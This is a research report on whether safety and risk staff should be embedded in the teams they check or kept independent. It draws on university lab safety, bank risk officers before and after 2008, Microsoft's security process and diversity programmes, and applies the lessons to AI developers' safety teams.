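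In private the scientists grumbled about both groups, so they didn't simply like one better. Huising argues that by doing the chores, the health physicists learned how each laboratory worked and built relationships they could draw on when they had to be strict. Huising calls the result relational authority, the ability to get people to comply voluntarily.

This evidence comes from two groups at one university, and scientists may also take radiation more seriously than a culture dish. But the comparison is unusually clean because both groups dealt with the same people under the same rules.

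At an AI developer, the chores might be maintaining the software that runs the tests, reading through hundreds of failed runs, or answering monitoring alarms at night. A safety team that writes policies and leaves this work to contractors is in much the same position as the biosafety officers.

However, the health physicists belonged to a central group with its own professional standards and did not work for the scientists. They gained influence by being present in the laboratory. Their success is a good argument for putting safety staff there every day, but it doesn't show that the head of the laboratory should decide their promotions.

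### Alchemy in the basement

Eastern also tried something closer to full integration. In 1999 inspectors from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recorded more than 3,000 violations at the university. They considered nearly all the violations minor but couldn't work out who was responsible for what. The university settled with the agency and formally transferred responsibility for safety from the specialists to the scientists and their departments. To help them, it hired coordinators who reported to the heads of the departments whose laboratories they inspected.

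Huising and Silbey's *Governing the gap* describes how the coordinators managed, based on fieldwork from 2001 to 2007. They struggled at first. They had little technical training, the specialists mostly ignored them, and the official checklist included questions such as whether chemicals were "stored appropriately" without defining the term.

The coordinators spent weeks answering one scientist's question about what could go down a laboratory sink. Some scientists were pouring chemical waste down the drain because they believed a treatment system purified it. The coordinators talked to scientists and specialists, studied blueprints, and used a contact in the facilities department to trace the pipes. One old building had once had a treatment system, so the specialists had allowed more waste down its drains, without explaining why. Scientists kept pouring waste down the drain when they moved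 to other buildings, and taught younger colleagues to do the same. Some buildings from the 1960s had tanks that neutralised acid, but later renovations had removed some of the tanks and disconnected others.

No central office had put all this together. The coordinators could because they were in the laboratories and had time to ask around. They pushed for a single sticker above the sinks, listing 11 categories of substances that could go down the drain. The specialists objected that no single rule could suit every laboratory. The coordinators accepted that but still chose one list, stricter than some laboratories needed, because people were more likely to follow it.

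AI developers could easily have the same problem. Suppose a company launches a model with a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology. A year later, another team offers the model to business customers through a different system without the filter, but everyone is used to having it and assumes it still works. A reviewer may find an accurate description of the filter in the safety documents, but someone who works among the product teams is more likely to notice that it is missing.

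Huising and Silbey identified three conditions the coordinators needed. The EPA was going to come back and check. The coordinators had few fixed duties, so they had time to investigate. And their managers let them pursue any question fully, even when that meant arguing with the central safety office. In the seventh year after the settlement, the EPA certified the university as compliant.

The second condition may be the hardest to meet at a company that releases a new model every few weeks. An efficiency review would probably lead managers to give more work to a safety specialist whose calendar was half empty. Eastern's senior managers never really saw how the coordinators worked together and credited a few impressive individuals instead, so they could have destroyed the arrangement without noticing.

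This kind of influence also has limits. Huising and Silbey describe its result as "close to compliant", meaning practice stays within a narrow band around the rule. That is good enough for most laboratory sinks, but less reassuring if the rule concerns help with a biological weapon, where one exception could do terrible harm. *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013) also discusses how high-status scientists and work that outsiders struggle to understand can escape safety rules, and both are common at AI developers.

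### Tools that managers want to use

A safety specialist can be well informed and still have no part in the decision. Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015), in *How do risk managers become influential?*, spent five years studying how risk managers at two British banks got the attention of decision-makers. They attribute much of this to what they call toolmaking, in which risk managers adopt, adapt and spread tools that bring their expertise into other people's work.

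*How experts gain influence*, a shorter article for managers by Mikes, Hall and Millo, calls the banks Saxon and Anglo. Their risk groups had the same influence in theory, but Saxon's group was involved in important work throughout the bank, while few people noticed Anglo's group outside its areas of expertise. Mikes and colleagues thought Saxon's risk managers were good at four things, and Anglo's at only some of them: finding new uses for their expertise, making tools, working with other people, and explaining technical matters.

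One of the tools was a template for scenario planning, which helps a manager think through what could go wrong and how to respond. *Do they look to you?* (2013), a blog summary of the research, describes how a risk group gave early versions to the managers of the bank's divisions, who could discuss them with their senior staff. The group then revised the design based on their comments. The managers were more likely to use the finished template because they had helped to make it.

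In exchange, the risk group gave up some control over the questions. A manager who helps design a template can ask for a clearer layout, but can also ask the group to drop the question that would cause the most trouble. Managers may also stop calling the risk group if the tool works so well that they can fill it in by themselves.

The AI equivalent might be a set of safety tests that runs automatically on every intermediate version of a model and displays the results beside the model's coding and mathematics scores. The research lead would then see a worrying biology score at the same time as an improved programming score. This could give a safety team more influence than a seat on a committee would. But if the research lead can also choose which tests are displayed, they may quietly remove the most awkward one.

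This influence usually takes years to build. CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists* describes related research on a risk manager at a British bank who began as a "box-ticker" and gained a much larger role over about a decade. She once sent 10,000 booklets around the bank to spread her department's view of risk. Mikes (2014), in *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer*, found that risk managers at a power company and a toy manufacturer also needed several years to adapt purchased tools to their companies. OpenAI's safety teams seem to have changed reporting lines twice in 2026, so they may have had to persuade new managers of the value of their tools each time.

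None of this shows that the banks became safer. Hall and colleagues studied influence, and a risk manager can gain influence by helping the business do what it already wants. In *Risk Management*, Kaplan and Mikes defend the practice partly because it lets companies "take on riskier projects and strategies". That is a fair aim for a firm whose investors bear most of the losses. An AI safety team that is popular because it always finds a way to launch may have plenty of influence but never use it to stop anything.

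### When safety is everyone's job

Companies that break up a safety team often say that safety will now be everyone's responsibility. Unusually good evidence about this idea comes from efforts to get more women and black people into management. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) combined a survey of 708 American workplaces with the figures employers had to report to the government each year from 1971 to 2002. They compared each workplace before and after it introduced a programme, allowing for changes in the economy and the local workforce.

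The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after an employer introduced a programme. A dash means no statistically clear change.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan with goals and a responsible officer | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
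| Diversity training for managers | – | −7% | – |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |

The first three programmes make particular people responsible for the result, and they did much better than training or ratings. Training also had better results for white women where somebody was responsible for diversity. The absolute changes were often small. On average, for example, a committee raised the share of black women among managers from 1.4 to 1.8 percent.

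Kalev and colleagues argue that companies are likely to neglect a goal that is "everyone's responsibility but no one's primary responsibility", because managers have production and sales targets to meet. Their comparison can't rule out that some employers appointed diversity staff just as their leaders began to care more about diversity, in which case the leaders may deserve some of the credit.

For AI developers, the results count against dissolving a safety team and giving every engineer a course on responsible AI. They are more favorable to a company that spreads the work but names a person for each part of it, as OpenAI says it has done for catastrophic risks. The committees' success is also encouraging for integration, because their members typically came from different departments and levels of management. They could find out what was happening in their own departments and take decisions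 back there.

But the employers in this study had an outcome that everyone could count each year. An AI developer can count completed safety reviews but not the disasters they prevented. A person responsible for safety is therefore harder to hold to account than a person responsible for hiring, and much easier to praise just for completing reviews.

### Early advice and a late check at Microsoft

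Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle resembles the work of an AI safety team more closely, because it deals with dangerous flaws in software that the company is in a hurry to sell. After a series of damaging computer worms, Bill Gates told employees in January 2002 to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Microsoft halted much of the work on Windows for several weeks while developers took security training and searched their code for flaws. In 2004 it made the lifecycle a permanent requirement for most of its important products.

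Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, security specialists at Microsoft, described the process in 2005. The central security team gives each product an adviser at the start. The product team draws up a threat model, which sets out how data moves through the software and how an attacker could abuse each part. Developers then follow rules for safer code and use automated tools to look for mistakes. Before release, the central team reviews the product's security a final time. Under the version Microsoft later published, if the adviser and the product team can't agree, the product doesn't ship until the team meets the requirements or senior executives decide the matter.

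This arrangement gives the product team most of the work and the responsibility, but not the final decision on whether it has done enough. The adviser can catch a fundamental flaw while there is still time to fix it. The final review gives the product team a reason to listen to the adviser in the first month.

Microsoft's early figures looked impressive. Windows XP, released before the process existed, had 119 vulnerabilities disclosed in its first year, compared with 66 for Windows Vista, which Microsoft built under the process. Microsoft's database software also improved, with 34 vulnerabilities disclosed in SQL Server 2000 over three years and three in SQL Server 2005 over the same length of time.

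Microsoft chose these comparisons, so the figures need some caution. A count of known flaws depends on how hard people look, and attackers may have had little reason to study Vista while most of their targets still used XP. The count also gives a minor flaw the same weight as one that lets a stranger take over a computer. Programming tools were improving throughout the industry, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway. The drop for SQL Server is so large that the process very likely helped, but nobody can say how much of the benefit came from the advisers, the final review, or an order from Bill Gates.

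The results also didn't last in every part of the company. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen signing key to read Microsoft-hosted email accounts, including those of senior American officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Reviewing each new product doesn't necessarily protect the keys a company uses to run its services. Microsoft responded by placing deputy security chiefs alongside its engineering groups and tying part of senior executives' pay to security, so it still considered working closely with the business part of the solution.

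AI developers could fairly easily copy the combination of an early adviser and a late check, but it would help them less. A reviewer can often see why a piece of code is unsafe by examining it, but nobody can find the dangerous part of a model by reading through its billions of numerical settings. Microsoft could also repair a product after release, whereas a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Both differences make the final review more important and its conclusion less certain.

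### What AI practitioners say would help

For a 2021 article, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. Many said the work began only after bad publicity or a complaint, and depended on individuals who did it on top of their normal jobs. Their companies often lacked suitable ways to measure success. The interviewees wanted to deal with problems earlier, as part of ordinary product development, and wanted their companies to reward people for doing so.

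Wesley Deng and colleagues found a partial version of this in a 2023 study of 23 practitioners at 17 companies. Staff who had little money or authority attached their fairness work to tasks product teams already had to do, such as privacy assessments. This got them into the process without a fight, but some feared that it compromised the work. A privacy form covers personal data, so other kinds of problems may go unmentioned.

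These interviews show what people in such jobs believe would help them, but not whether companies that followed the advice released safer products. Still, the practitioners asked for harder changes than a new place on the organisation chart. An ethics specialist who moves into a product team gains little if the team's targets and schedule stay the same.

### Who should pay?

The argument about budgets has the least evidence behind it. When NASA's programmes paid for their own safety services, the safety staff depended financially on the people they checked. A product manager can cut a safety budget as easily as a chief executive can, and has more reason to do it near a deadline.

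A better arrangement is to make the business fund safety work without letting it choose the amount. At Eastern, the departments transferred money to the central administration for the specialists' services. An AI developer could similarly reserve a fixed share of the computing power in every large training run for safety tests, and let someone outside the research team change that share. This would tie the safety budget to the amount of risky work, but it would protect the budget only as long as the research team couldn't grant itself an exception. OpenAI's new monitoring, which research teams fund as part of a run, is a step in this direction.

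### Closeness without a shared boss

The cases in which closeness seems to have helped have something in common that is easy to miss.

| Safety or risk staff | Whom they answered to | What gave them weight | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health physicists at Eastern | A central specialist group | Formal authority and daily contact | Scientists complied, and the group kept control of its work |
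| Coordinators at Eastern | Heads of the departments they inspected | A regulator that would return | The regulator certified the university |
| Saxon's risk managers | The bank's risk group | Tools that managers used | The group took part in decisions throughout the bank |
| Microsoft's security advisers | A central security team | A compulsory review before release | Fewer known flaws in some products |

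Only the coordinators reported to the part of the organisation they were checking, and they had the backing of a federal agency. The others worked closely with the business but reported to someone else. On this evidence, OpenAI could have sent its safety specialists to every research meeting without making them report to a research executive.

The best reply is that a reporting line can itself provide access. Research managers may share half-formed plans more freely with their own staff than with visitors, even frequent ones. DeepMind's responsibility staff feared something like this when Google moved them out. The reply has some force, but a company might get the same access by giving safety staff the right to attend meetings and use the research team's systems. Few developers seem to have tried that seriously before changing the reporting line.

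### Does familiarity breed capture?

Safety staff who work with a product team every day risk being co-opted by it. Kaplan and Mikes warn that risk management has to overcome "severe individual and organizational biases". A tester who has spent six months helping build a model may be as optimistic about it as the engineers.

Eastern's experience suggests that capture isn't inevitable. The health physicists used their relationships to discipline scientists as well as to accommodate them, and the coordinators ended up with a rule stricter than some laboratories needed. But neither group had to tell a scientist to abandon a billion-dollar project. Putting waste in a bottle takes a scientist only a few minutes. Much more is at stake in an AI launch, so good relationships may not survive a serious objection.

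A company can also employ a mix of people. For *Weaving Straw into Gold* (2014), Rodrigo Canales studied loan officers at Mexican microfinance lenders, some of whom stuck to the rules while others bent them for customers they knew well. Canales found that branches with both kinds of officer had the best repayment record. The flexible officers presumably knew things about their customers that the rules didn't cover, and the strict ones could notice when a colleague had become too generous.

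An AI developer could get a similar mixture by pairing each embedded tester with a reviewer who has never worked on that model. The tester would explain what the results mean and why a low score might be misleading. The reviewer would ask why the team had accepted something it had called unacceptable a few months earlier. They would sometimes disagree, and the arrangement would do little good if the tester's manager could settle the argument.

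## What did banks change about their risk functions after 2008?

Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, large banks had both risk specialists who worked beside traders and reviewers who worked separately, but some still lost tens of billions of dollars on American mortgages. Official inquiries found that some risk managers missed the danger, while others saw it but lacked the standing to act. Regulators responded with rules about whom a chief risk officer (CRO) reports to and who can dismiss one. Since late 2025, American regulators have been loosening some of those rules and the supervision that enforces them.

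### Who heard the bad news in 2006?

In March 2008, the Senior Supervisors Group, a group of supervisors from five countries, published *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence*, which compares eleven large banks and securities firms over the period to the end of 2007. Most of the losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), bundles of debt that banks cut into slices with different levels of risk. Some firms had kept huge amounts of the "super-senior" slices, which were supposed to be the safest, without understanding how much they could lose.

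By the first half of 2007, senior managers at nearly all the firms were discussing the trouble in the mortgage market, but at some firms staff had raised it with them as early as the summer of 2006. Those firms had up to a year to sell or hedge their riskiest holdings while doing so was still cheap. At other firms, layers of management delayed or distorted the news before it reached senior managers.

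Firms also had trouble sharing information between business units. Some managers noticed that lenders were becoming careless about who got a loan, but colleagues elsewhere in the same firm didn't know and kept buying the loans. Some of the more successful firms asked their consumer lending businesses about default rates and used the answers to decide how much CDO risk to take.

The supervisors wrote that a lack of independence "was not cited as an issue" at any of the firms. Risk managers at the firms that avoided large losses had independence and authority and dealt directly with senior business managers, while those at the firms that did worse had less contact with the business.

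This evidence is suggestive at best. The supervisors relied mainly on interviews with managers who already knew how 2007 had turned out, and managers who have done well tend to remember their discussions as good ones. The review also ended nine months before the worst of the crisis, so a firm that looked careful in December 2007 could still have been in serious trouble by autumn 2008.

### UBS counted a large risk as zero

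The Swiss bank UBS wrote down its subprime mortgage holdings by $18.7 billion in 2007 and by another $19 billion in the first quarter of 2008. In a report to shareholders, UBS blamed a lack of attention, overconfidence and poor risk procedures, according to the Risk.net article *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

The shareholder report describes one procedure that went badly wrong. UBS's traders bought protection against the first 2 to 4 percent of losses on some super-senior slices, because past prices suggested losses would go no further. The bank's risk systems then treated these positions as fully hedged and counted them as zero against the traders' limits, so a trader could add another billion dollars of them without getting closer to a limit.

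UBS's risk controllers were formally separate from the traders, but they accepted the high credit ratings on these securities and didn't look hard enough at the underlying mortgages. Staff in market risk, credit risk and finance wrote separate reports, and nobody combined them to show how much the bank would lose in total if American house prices fell. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission (2008), then the country's bank regulator, also investigated the 2007 losses and concluded that UBS's leaders had not grasped the size of the exposure until August 2007.

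### Lehman exceeded its own limits

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, had a risk function of about 450 staff that people in the industry widely considered among the best. Valukas (2010) reported these findings in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, an investigation for the bankruptcy court. Lehman put its market risk managers on the trading floors so that they would work closely with the traders.

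In 2006, Lehman's leaders decided to grow quickly by investing more of the firm's own money in commercial property, corporate takeovers and other assets that would be hard to sell in a downturn. The risk from these investments soon reached the firm's main control, a limit on how much it was prepared to lose in a year. Managers raised this limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion. For several months in 2007, they also left a $2.3 billion stake in Archstone, a property company, out of the calculation. If they had included it promptly, they would have seen that Lehman was over its limit.

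Lehman also limited the size of any single deal. Valukas told the House Financial Services Committee (2010) that managers decided in late 2006 to disregard this limit because it had lost them profitable business, and then closed dozens of deals far above it. The next summer, when executives worried about funding everything they had promised to, one of them wrote, "In case we ever forget; this is why one has concentration limits".

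Madelyn Antoncic was Lehman's CRO during most of this expansion. Press reports before the collapse said the firm had removed her in 2007 because she opposed the expansion. Her successor, Christopher O'Meara, had been the chief financial officer. Valukas found that the top job in market risk stayed empty throughout 2007 and 2008. Two weeks before the bankruptcy, the head of credit risk wrote to O'Meara that the risk function had "lacked sufficient authority within the Firm" and that the business had dominated decisions.

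The examiner nevertheless found no good grounds for suing Lehman's executives or directors over their handling of risk. The limits were the firm's own, and no law required managers to obey them. The failure of bad news to reach the top was only part of the problem. Managers had told the board more than once that Lehman was taking more risk and had gone over its firm-wide limit, though they left out some important details. The directors generally said they would have liked to hear more about serious, lasting problems but would not necessarily have acted on the information. Lehman also went through its risk figures every month with its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

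### A dismissal at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, until 2005. In February 2009, after Lloyds had rescued HBOS by taking it over, he told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He said James Crosby, the chief executive, had dismissed him for this and replaced him with someone who had never worked in risk management.

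HBOS replied that the accounting firm KPMG had investigated Moore's allegations in 2005 and found no merit in them. Moore objected that KPMG was hardly independent because it was also the bank's auditor. Crosby denied the allegations too, but resigned that week as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, which regulated British banks at the time.

Outsiders cannot easily tell why Moore lost his job. His warnings were mainly about retail sales, while many of the bank's worst losses came from lending to companies, so keeping him might not have saved it. But in 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reached a similar view of the risk function as a whole, finding that the group's risk staff had low status compared with the operating divisions. Successive group risk directors lacked experience of the work and knew that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank.

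### Who can hire, pay and remove the risk chief?

Reform took several years. In October 2009 the supervisors published a second report, which concluded that firms had made progress but that underlying weaknesses in governance and incentives remained, according to the New York Fed's summary, *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Report on Risk Management Practices* (2009). Regulators then turned their advice about risk chiefs into formal standards.

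The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, published its *Corporate governance principles for banks* in 2015. In the United States, the Federal Reserve adopted Regulation YY in 2014 for the parent companies of large banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its "heightened standards" the same year for the banks themselves, so one banking group may have to follow both.

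| Question | Basel principles | Regulation YY | OCC heightened standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the risk chief report to? | The board or its risk committee, though other reporting lines may vary | Both the risk committee and the chief executive | The chief executive, with no business executive in charge of the risk unit |
| Who decides on hiring and removal? | The board or its risk committee approves both | The company must appoint a CRO, but there is no rule on who may remove one | The board or its risk committee approves both |
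| Who controls the risk chief's pay? | The board or its risk committee approves it, along with the budget | The company, which must make the pay consistent with an objective view of risk | The board or its risk committee approves it every year |
| What access to the board is guaranteed? | Direct access, including meetings without executive directors | Reports to the risk committee at least every quarter | Unrestricted access to the board and its committees |
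| What can supervisors do about a breach? | Whatever national law allows | Order the company to comply, or fine it | Demand a plan, then issue an order that courts can enforce |

#### Basel makes a dismissal public

Under the Basel principles, a bank that removes its chief risk officer (CRO) should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A chief executive can still remove a troublesome CRO, but has to persuade the board first, and the supervisor may ask to hear the CRO's side. Moore held a more junior post, so even this rule might not have covered him.

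The Committee also says the CRO should not run a business line or double as the finance chief. It says a bank should delay a new product until it has adequate risk processes for it. This is fairly close to stop authority, although the principles don't give the CRO a personal veto over a deal.

The Committee can't enforce any of this, because its standards bind a bank only when a country adopts them. The European Union has written part of it into law, so a bank there may not remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role.

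#### The Federal Reserve requires a separate risk committee

The full version of Regulation YY now applies to bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. Their boards need a risk committee that has no other job and meets at least every quarter. An independent director must chair it, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. Companies with $50 billion to $100 billion need a risk committee but not a chief risk officer.

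The CRO oversees limits for the whole enterprise and must report emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management to the committee. Reporting to both the committee and the chief executive gives the CRO a boss outside management, but the CRO still answers to the chief executive day to day. The Federal Reserve didn't specify who may remove a CRO, so protection from removal depends on the company's own rules or on other regulators.

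#### The OCC wants the board to hear about disagreements

The OCC's standards go further on disagreements between risk managers and executives. If independent risk staff assess a significant risk differently from a business unit, they should tell the chief executive and the board or its risk committee. They should also tell the board or its committee when they disagree with the chief executive about a significant risk, and report significant cases in which the chief executive ignores the bank's risk framework or lets a business unit ignore it.

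This matters because a risk chief with unrestricted access to the board may still be reluctant to use it. Choosing to go over the chief executive's head looks disloyal, and it is easier to do when the risk chief can point to a standard that calls for it.

A bank also has to set out in advance how serious different breaches of a limit are, when staff must tell the board and the OCC, how the bank will fix the problem, and what will happen to the people responsible. Under such a system, Lehman's managers could still have asked for a higher limit, but they would have found it harder to ignore the old one.

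The OCC issued these standards as guidelines rather than as an ordinary regulation, so it can decide whether to ask a bank that falls short for a plan to fix the problem. If the bank doesn't produce an acceptable plan or doesn't carry it out, the OCC can issue an order and then impose fines or go to court.

None of these American rules would have covered Lehman in 2007 even if they had existed, because it was an investment bank under a different regulator. Rules that did cover it might not have changed its strategy either. Its directors already knew Lehman was over its limit, and a board that agrees with the chief executive about growth can approve a higher limit or a new risk chief without breaking the rules.

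### Integrated and independent at the same time

These changes made risk management more integrated as well as more independent, although banks often describe them in terms of independence. Under Regulation YY, the Federal Reserve requires a company to have processes that ensure the independence of its risk function and processes that integrate risk management with managers' goals and pay throughout the company.

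A bank can meet both requirements, either one, or neither. Integration here means that everyone uses one set of limits, staff add up each kind of risk across the whole bank, and business managers answer for the risks they take. Independence means that those managers don't decide whether the chief risk officer keeps the job or gets a bonus.

UBS kept its risk controllers separate from its traders but didn't integrate them enough. The controllers had no combined view of the mortgage risk, so they had little basis for objecting. Lehman was much more integrated, with risk managers on the trading floors and one headline figure for most of the firm's risks, but no one could make the firm act on that figure when the chief executive wanted to grow. More independence alone would not have shown UBS's controllers what was in the CDOs, and even closer contact with the traders would probably not have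 helped Antoncic at Lehman.

The OCC's standards use the three lines model, in which business units are responsible for their own risks but independent staff challenge those units. The Basel Committee likewise lets risk managers work closely with business units, as long as the risk managers remain sufficiently independent and don't help generate revenue.

Some tension remains in practice, because traders may talk less to a risk manager who reports a disagreement to the board.

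### American regulators loosen their grip

The American rules are now under pressure, mostly because regulators argue that supervision has become too concerned with paperwork, not because they object to independent risk chiefs. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its ratings for large banks so that a bank with a weakness in governance and controls can still count as "well managed" if the weakness is not of the most serious grade and its capital and liquidity are sound. Previously, one deficient rating was enough to lose that status, which a bank needs for some kinds of expansion.

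The following month the OCC proposed a much larger change, which would raise the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion (Federal Register, 2025). The number of banks covered would fall from 38 to eight, which belong to five banking groups. The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank with unusually complex or risky operations, but it expects to do this only in extraordinary circumstances.

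The OCC argues that the standards are so prescriptive that boards spend time satisfying them instead of overseeing strategy and the largest risks. It still expects the other 30 banks to have strong risk management, but they could design their own processes, and examiners would no longer compare those with a detailed list.

Many of the 30 would still belong to groups subject to Regulation YY, so their parent companies would keep a CRO and a risk committee. But the banks would no longer have to meet the OCC's standards on board approval for removing a CRO and on reporting the CRO's disagreements with the chief executive, which matter most when a CRO has bad news. Regulation YY has no direct equivalent of either standard.

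In the proposal, the OCC also asks whether it should rescind the standards altogether, and whether it should remove or refine the section on boards challenging management. It also asks whether to clarify that directors may rely on risk assessments from the business units themselves, as well as those from independent risk staff and auditors. The OCC may decide against all of these changes. As of early September, its list of final rules for 2026 did not include a decision on the standards.

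In April the OCC (2026) already rescinded a related set of guidelines, its recovery planning standards. These had asked large banks to plan how they would survive a severe shock. In 2016 the OCC applied them to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. It raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018 and lowered it to $100 billion in 2024 (OCC, 2026).

#### What examiners can criticise

A rule about reporting lines is more useful if an examiner can object when a bank ignores it. On 27 August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) finalised a joint rule that limits such objections. Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that the rule directs examiners towards material financial risks and restricts how far they can look back. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* contrasts this focus on financial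 risks with concerns about process and documentation.

The rule covers enforcement actions and "matters requiring attention", the formal warnings that examiners give a bank's board and managers. The OCC (2026) said it had also substantially revised its internal manuals on both. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the higher bar leaves more of the responsibility for managing risk to the banks.

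Lehman's history gives some support to both sides of this argument. An examiner would have found little to criticise in its policies, committees and staff numbers but plenty to worry about in its commercial property, which favours the new approach. But Lehman's managers began to disregard their limits in 2006, when the firm was still making a lot of money, and the clearest warning then was that they had stopped following their own process. The effect of the new approach will depend largely on whether examiners treat a repeatedly broken limit as a material financial risk or as a documentation problem.

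## Did independent risk functions make banks safer?

Banks with stronger risk functions seem to have fared somewhat better in the 2007–2008 crisis. But there is little evidence that forcing a bank to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) makes it safer, and one study links new CROs to more trading in risky derivatives. The findings differ partly because researchers measured different things. All of them also had trouble separating the effect of a CRO from the traits of the banks that choose to appoint one.

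### Careful banks hire careful people

A cautious bank may appoint a powerful risk chief and also turn down dubious mortgages that it would have rejected without one. A researcher who compares this bank with a reckless one will then overestimate the risk chief's effect.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A bank that plans to take large risks needs a good risk chief more, so a simple comparison between banks could make a useful risk chief look useless or even harmful.

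No study has assigned risk chiefs to banks at random, which would be the ideal test. Researchers have instead compared each bank with itself over time, looked for outside events that pushed banks to change, or warned readers that the lack of random assignment limits their findings.

### An index of risk management strength

The best-known study is by Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They collected data by hand from the filings of 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each company's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009 on six points:

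- whether it had a CRO or someone equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how the CRO's pay, without stock and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay;
- whether at least one independent director on the board committee that oversaw risk had worked in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

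The Risk Management Index combines the six measures. A statistical method sets their weights based on how the measures vary together, so the researchers didn't have to choose the weights themselves.

Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Shares fell by an average of 4.7 percent on those days.

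Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average bank and one in the top sixth, had 10.6 percent lower tail risk. Its return on assets was 89 percent higher relative to the average, probably such a large figure because the average bank earned very little in those years. Ellul and Yerramilli urged caution about the size of these crisis effects.

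The figures for the longer period, 1995 to 2010, are more modest. The same step up the index was associated with 5.4 percent lower tail risk in comparisons between banks, and 13.2 percent lower in comparisons of the same bank across years. A typical fall on a bad day would shrink from 4.7 percent to between 4.1 and 4.4 percent, which is worthwhile but too small to make the difference between a safe bank and a failing one.

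#### How they dealt with selection

Comparing a bank with itself over time removes any permanent differences in caution between banks. If a bank was always cautious, its caution can't explain why its risk fell in the years after it strengthened its risk function. But a bank can also become more cautious, for instance after a scare or under a new chief executive, and change its trading and its risk function together.

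To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli studied the period after 1998, when a financial crisis in Russia hurt many American banks. For each bank, they calculated how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, and used this to predict the bank's own score from 2001 onwards. Banks with higher predicted scores had lower risk. A bank's temperament shouldn't affect what its peers did, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a plain comparison. It isn't conclusive, because banks of similar size face similar regulators and markets, and whatever pushed them to hire risk chiefs may have made them more careful in other ways.

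Ellul and Yerramilli also used the 1998 Russian crisis to examine the selection problem directly. If banks chose their risk functions to match their dangers, those with the worst losses in the crisis should have strengthened theirs the most. They didn't, and their risk functions scored lower than other banks' in later years. This suggests that each bank has a fairly fixed way of doing business, which shapes both the risks it takes and how much it listens to people who worry about those risks. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not entirely explain their results, but believed such changes also mattered.

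#### What the index leaves out

The index measures rank, pay and committee activity, which are signs of standing inside a company. It doesn't record whether the risk chief ever stopped a trade, and the main version doesn't record whom the risk chief reports to. In an internet appendix, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) added reporting to the board to the index and got similar results, but this doesn't show that the reporting line has an effect of its own.

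It is also unclear which parts of the index matter. When Ellul and Yerramilli replaced it with separate measures of the CRO's relative pay and the quality of board oversight, higher relative pay was associated with higher profits in the crisis, while better oversight was associated with fewer bad loans and lower tail risk. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure on its own had a clear link to tail risk. A bank that copied one feature of the high scorers, such as a well-paid CRO, couldn't count on the same results.

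Some of the study's early claims didn't hold up. Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2010), an earlier draft, reported that banks with high scores held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives in the crisis. Neither result was statistically clear in the 2012 version, which accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more of both. The study therefore supports the view that banks with strong risk functions suffered less, but not the more specific claim that their risk chiefs kept them out of the mortgage market.

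By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, up from 40 percent in 1994, but having someone in that job was not enough to prevent a banking crisis.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) is the study most often cited in favour of reporting directly to the board. It examined how the governance of 372 American banks in 2006 related to their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank lost 38 percent of its value.

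Having a CRO on the executive board made no clear difference to returns. For 85 larger banks, Aebi and colleagues also identified whom the CRO reported to. They compared banks whose CRO reported to the board, and banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive, with the remaining banks. After allowing for size, capital and other features, returns were 24 to 33 percentage points higher in the first group and 28 to 37 points lower in the second, depending on which features were included. These differences are very large, given that the 85 banks lost 26 percent on average.

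But only seven of the 85 banks had a risk chief who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks in either group could produce much of the result. Aebi and colleagues checked the result in many ways, using other measures of profit and other definitions of the crisis period, and it held each time. However, all of these checks use the same 13 banks, so they don't solve the problem of small numbers.

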